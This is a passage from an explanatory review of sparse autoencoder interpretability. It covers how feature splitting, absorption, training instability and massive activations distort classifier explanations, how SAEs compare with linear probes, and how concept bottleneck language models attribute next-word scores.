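An edit to a feature can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that feature to produce it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which the edited direction had two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first part to the second, which changed the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Conversely, removing a feature that the model does use may change nothing, because the model may have a second route to the same answer.

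### How faults in the SAE affect an explanation

Even if we only want to explain the classifier, each feature's contribution is only as meaningful as the feature itself. In feature splitting, an SAE spreads one concept over several features. For example, it might have separate features for guns, knives and explosives instead of one for weapons. Each then makes a small contribution, so a reader could miss how much weapons matter overall. A limit of 16 features makes this worse, because the classifier may include guns and explosives but leave out knives. Mueller and colleagues found that concepts were typically spread over about ten features, so a single concept could take up most of the 16. If the related features have clear names, the reader can add up their contributions.

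Absorption, in which a specialised feature replaces a general one, is harder to correct. Suppose the weapons feature usually contributes 1.0 to the score but stays at zero when the explosives feature is active. A linear classifier can compensate by adding 1.0 to the explosives feature's contribution. The score is then right, but the explanation exaggerates the importance of explosives. A small tree that first tests whether the weapons feature is active would send prompts about explosives down the wrong branch, and would need another test there to correct the mistake.

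Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on more data doesn't reliably reduce feature absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data often showed less absorption.

The same study shows that SAE features can change greatly with the amount of training data. For one type of SAE on a small Gemma model, only 2% of features after 5 million training tokens, and 29% after 50 million, closely matched a feature in the version trained on 500 million. Yet single features from these SAEs were about equally good at detecting chosen concepts. Classifiers trained on two of these SAEs could therefore have nearly the same accuracy but give different explanations, because each relies on features that the other SAE doesn't have.

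The random start of training also affects which features an SAE learns. When Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from Llama 3 with different random starts, only 30% of features recurred. Recurring features may be more useful, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that they carry most of the information needed for prediction. A sensible precaution is to train several SAEs and rely only on features that appear in all of them. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did this with four SAEs. A version of their bright-event feature appeared in all four and passed every check in three, but their noisy-event feature passed every check in only one.

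Some of the instability arises because, in many language models, a few activation values are far larger than the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values caused 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of the models they tested to lie along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction with one feature, or with many features that each point partly along it and whose other parts cancel out. Each training run finds a different set, usually about 1% of the SAE's features.

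These features look important because removing one disturbs the cancellation and damages the model's output. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by this kind of damage, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A classifier whose inputs were chosen by such a ranking would therefore rely mostly on features specific to one training run. Choosing features by the difference between their class averages could have a similar problem, since features that rebuild a very large component may have large values.

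The effect also makes SAEs look more complete than they are. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE accounted for 99.96% of the variation in the activations, but nearly all of that variation lay along the one dominant direction. The SAE missed 33% of the variation in the other directions, which a classifier would use to detect topics or harmful intent.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But the share across all features stayed between 44% and 68%, so the remedy fixes the ranking more than the general instability. The two Gemma models they tested had much less of the problem to begin with (87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred), so it probably doesn't explain the poor results of SAE classifiers on Gemma.

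Encoding error, where the SAE assigns the wrong values to its features, might explain some of them. An SAE's encoder computes all of its features in one quick step, which it learns from the combinations of concepts in its training data. Suppose texts about medicine and texts about law both often mention insurance, but few texts combine medicine and law. Given a report of a malpractice case that never mentions insurance, the encoder might still activate the insurance feature because it usually accompanies each of the other two. That feature would then contribute to the classifier's prediction.

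In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on new combinations like this, using synthetic data with known concepts, and the SAEs did badly. The researchers then replaced the encoder with a slower method that takes each input separately and searches for a few dictionary directions that can rebuild it. The search still fell short with the SAE's own dictionary but recovered the concepts almost perfectly with the true one. The main fault was therefore in the directions the SAE had learned, and a better encoder alone wouldn't fix it.

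They also argue that linear probes have a weakness. A language model probably represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, and a linear readout needs more dimensions than a search does to tell them apart. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, their formulas give about 920 dimensions for the search and 20,000 for a linear readout, while a typical model has around 4,096. These figures are rough because they leave out unknown constant factors, but they give a reason to expect that probes, too, could fail on new combinations of concepts.

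On real activations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues combined the search with a dictionary learned by an older method. This combination did better than one common type of SAE on all eight datasets they tried with a Gemma model. Better dictionaries may therefore improve the approach, but they found that both the SAE and the older method learned poor dictionaries when there were many concepts.

### What named features offer without higher accuracy

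Describing a classifier's features can show that it relies on something irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on three tasks where their SAE classifiers had performed poorly on new kinds of text. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a language model described the eight features that differed most between the classes, and a second model ranked them by relevance. The second model ranked a feature for mentions of living rooms first and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments last.

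Cutting the list from eight features to one raised the AUROC on the new texts by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another. For the third task, recognising politicians, the paper reports an increase of 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight features, so the figure is presumably a decrease. People can't edit an ordinary probe this way, because its inputs have no descriptions. But someone has to judge which features are relevant, and the third task shows that removing apparently irrelevant ones can hurt performance.

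Features can also help people look for errors in a dataset. Kerrigan and colleagues' tool, SAEfarer, works with a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science. Its SAE has 6,144 features, eight of which are active on any token. For each feature, the tool collects the articles that activate it and counts the model's correct and incorrect predictions on them. A user can then find, for example, the features most often active when the model labels a science article as business.

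Such a list could reveal a misleading cue. If a feature for company names were active in most of these errors, the model might be treating any mention of a company as a sign of business news. The list could also reveal bad labels, because some of those articles might really be about business. In a trial with five PhD students, some participants found features with high error rates where the model's mistakes seemed reasonable. They couldn't tell whether the model or the label was wrong without reading the whole text, and the tool showed only a few words around each active token.

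These uses don't necessarily require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with ordinary probes when looking for misleading cues and poor data. For example, we can look for bad labels by training a probe and reading the examples where it confidently disagrees with the label. We can look for a misleading cue by running the probe on unrelated texts and seeing which score highest.

The best remaining argument for SAEs is that they can find things nobody thought to look for. They learn features without labels, whereas a probe needs labels for a concept somebody has already named. Kerrigan and colleagues describe how Movva and colleagues used this in HypotheSAEs, which turns features into written hypotheses about what distinguishes the labels in a dataset. A contributor to the discussion of *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* also thought the negative results matter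 little to people who want SAEs only for discovery.

Features found by an SAE still have to be tested. In the neutrino study, some features varied with the direction of the event, a property the researchers hadn't specified in advance, but none of them passed the checks against other properties. So an SAE may be most useful at the start of an investigation, for suggesting concepts. Researchers can then label some examples of a concept and train a probe, which will probably detect it more accurately than the SAE feature.

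### Language models with a built-in concept layer

All of these classifiers sit outside the language model, so even a perfect explanation of one leaves the model's own answers unexplained. A concept bottleneck language model has the concept layer inside it. At each position in a text, the lower part of the network computes values c₁, …, cₘ for a list of named concepts. The last step is linear, and the score for each possible next word v is

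score(v) = bᵥ + wᵥ₁c₁ + … + wᵥₘcₘ + rᵥ.

Here bᵥ is a constant and the w's are weights. The remainder, rᵥ, reaches the output without passing through any named concept. Unlike the weights of an outside classifier, these weights are part of the model's own calculation, so a contribution of 1.2 from the concept "medical" to the score for "doctor" is an amount the model actually added when computing that score.

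In a strict bottleneck, the remainder is zero. But a list of concepts is unlikely to cover everything that affects word choice, including grammar, rhythm, spelling and facts about individual people. A designer who wants fluent text therefore has a strong reason to allow a remainder.

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The loan application was", and "approved" scores 2.0 higher than "refused". The named concepts account for 0.6 of the difference, mostly through "good credit history", and the remainder accounts for 1.4. The model gives "approved" about 7.4 times the probability of "refused". With the named concepts alone, the ratio would be only 1.8. An explanation that lists "good credit history" as the main reason is correct about the named concepts, but most of the difference in score comes from the remainder.

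The share of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct is a poor measure of how much that remainder influences the prediction. Delisle and Tan's SAE for Qwen left out 0.04% of the total variation, but that was a third of the variation outside the dominant direction. A remainder that is small inside the network can also determine the next word if the output weights magnify it. Two more informative measures are how much the remainder contributes to the difference between the top two words' scores and how often the chosen word changes when the remainder is set to zero.

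Removing the remainder altogether wouldn't guarantee a correct explanation, because the missing information could leak into the named concepts, as in the bone-spur example.

The sum also explains only one word. A 200-word answer takes roughly 200 sums, and each word affects the concept values for the words that follow. If "good credit history" has a high value when the model writes "approved", a loan officer who wants to know which part of the application raised it would have to trace the layers below the concepts, which are as hard to follow as those of any other language model.
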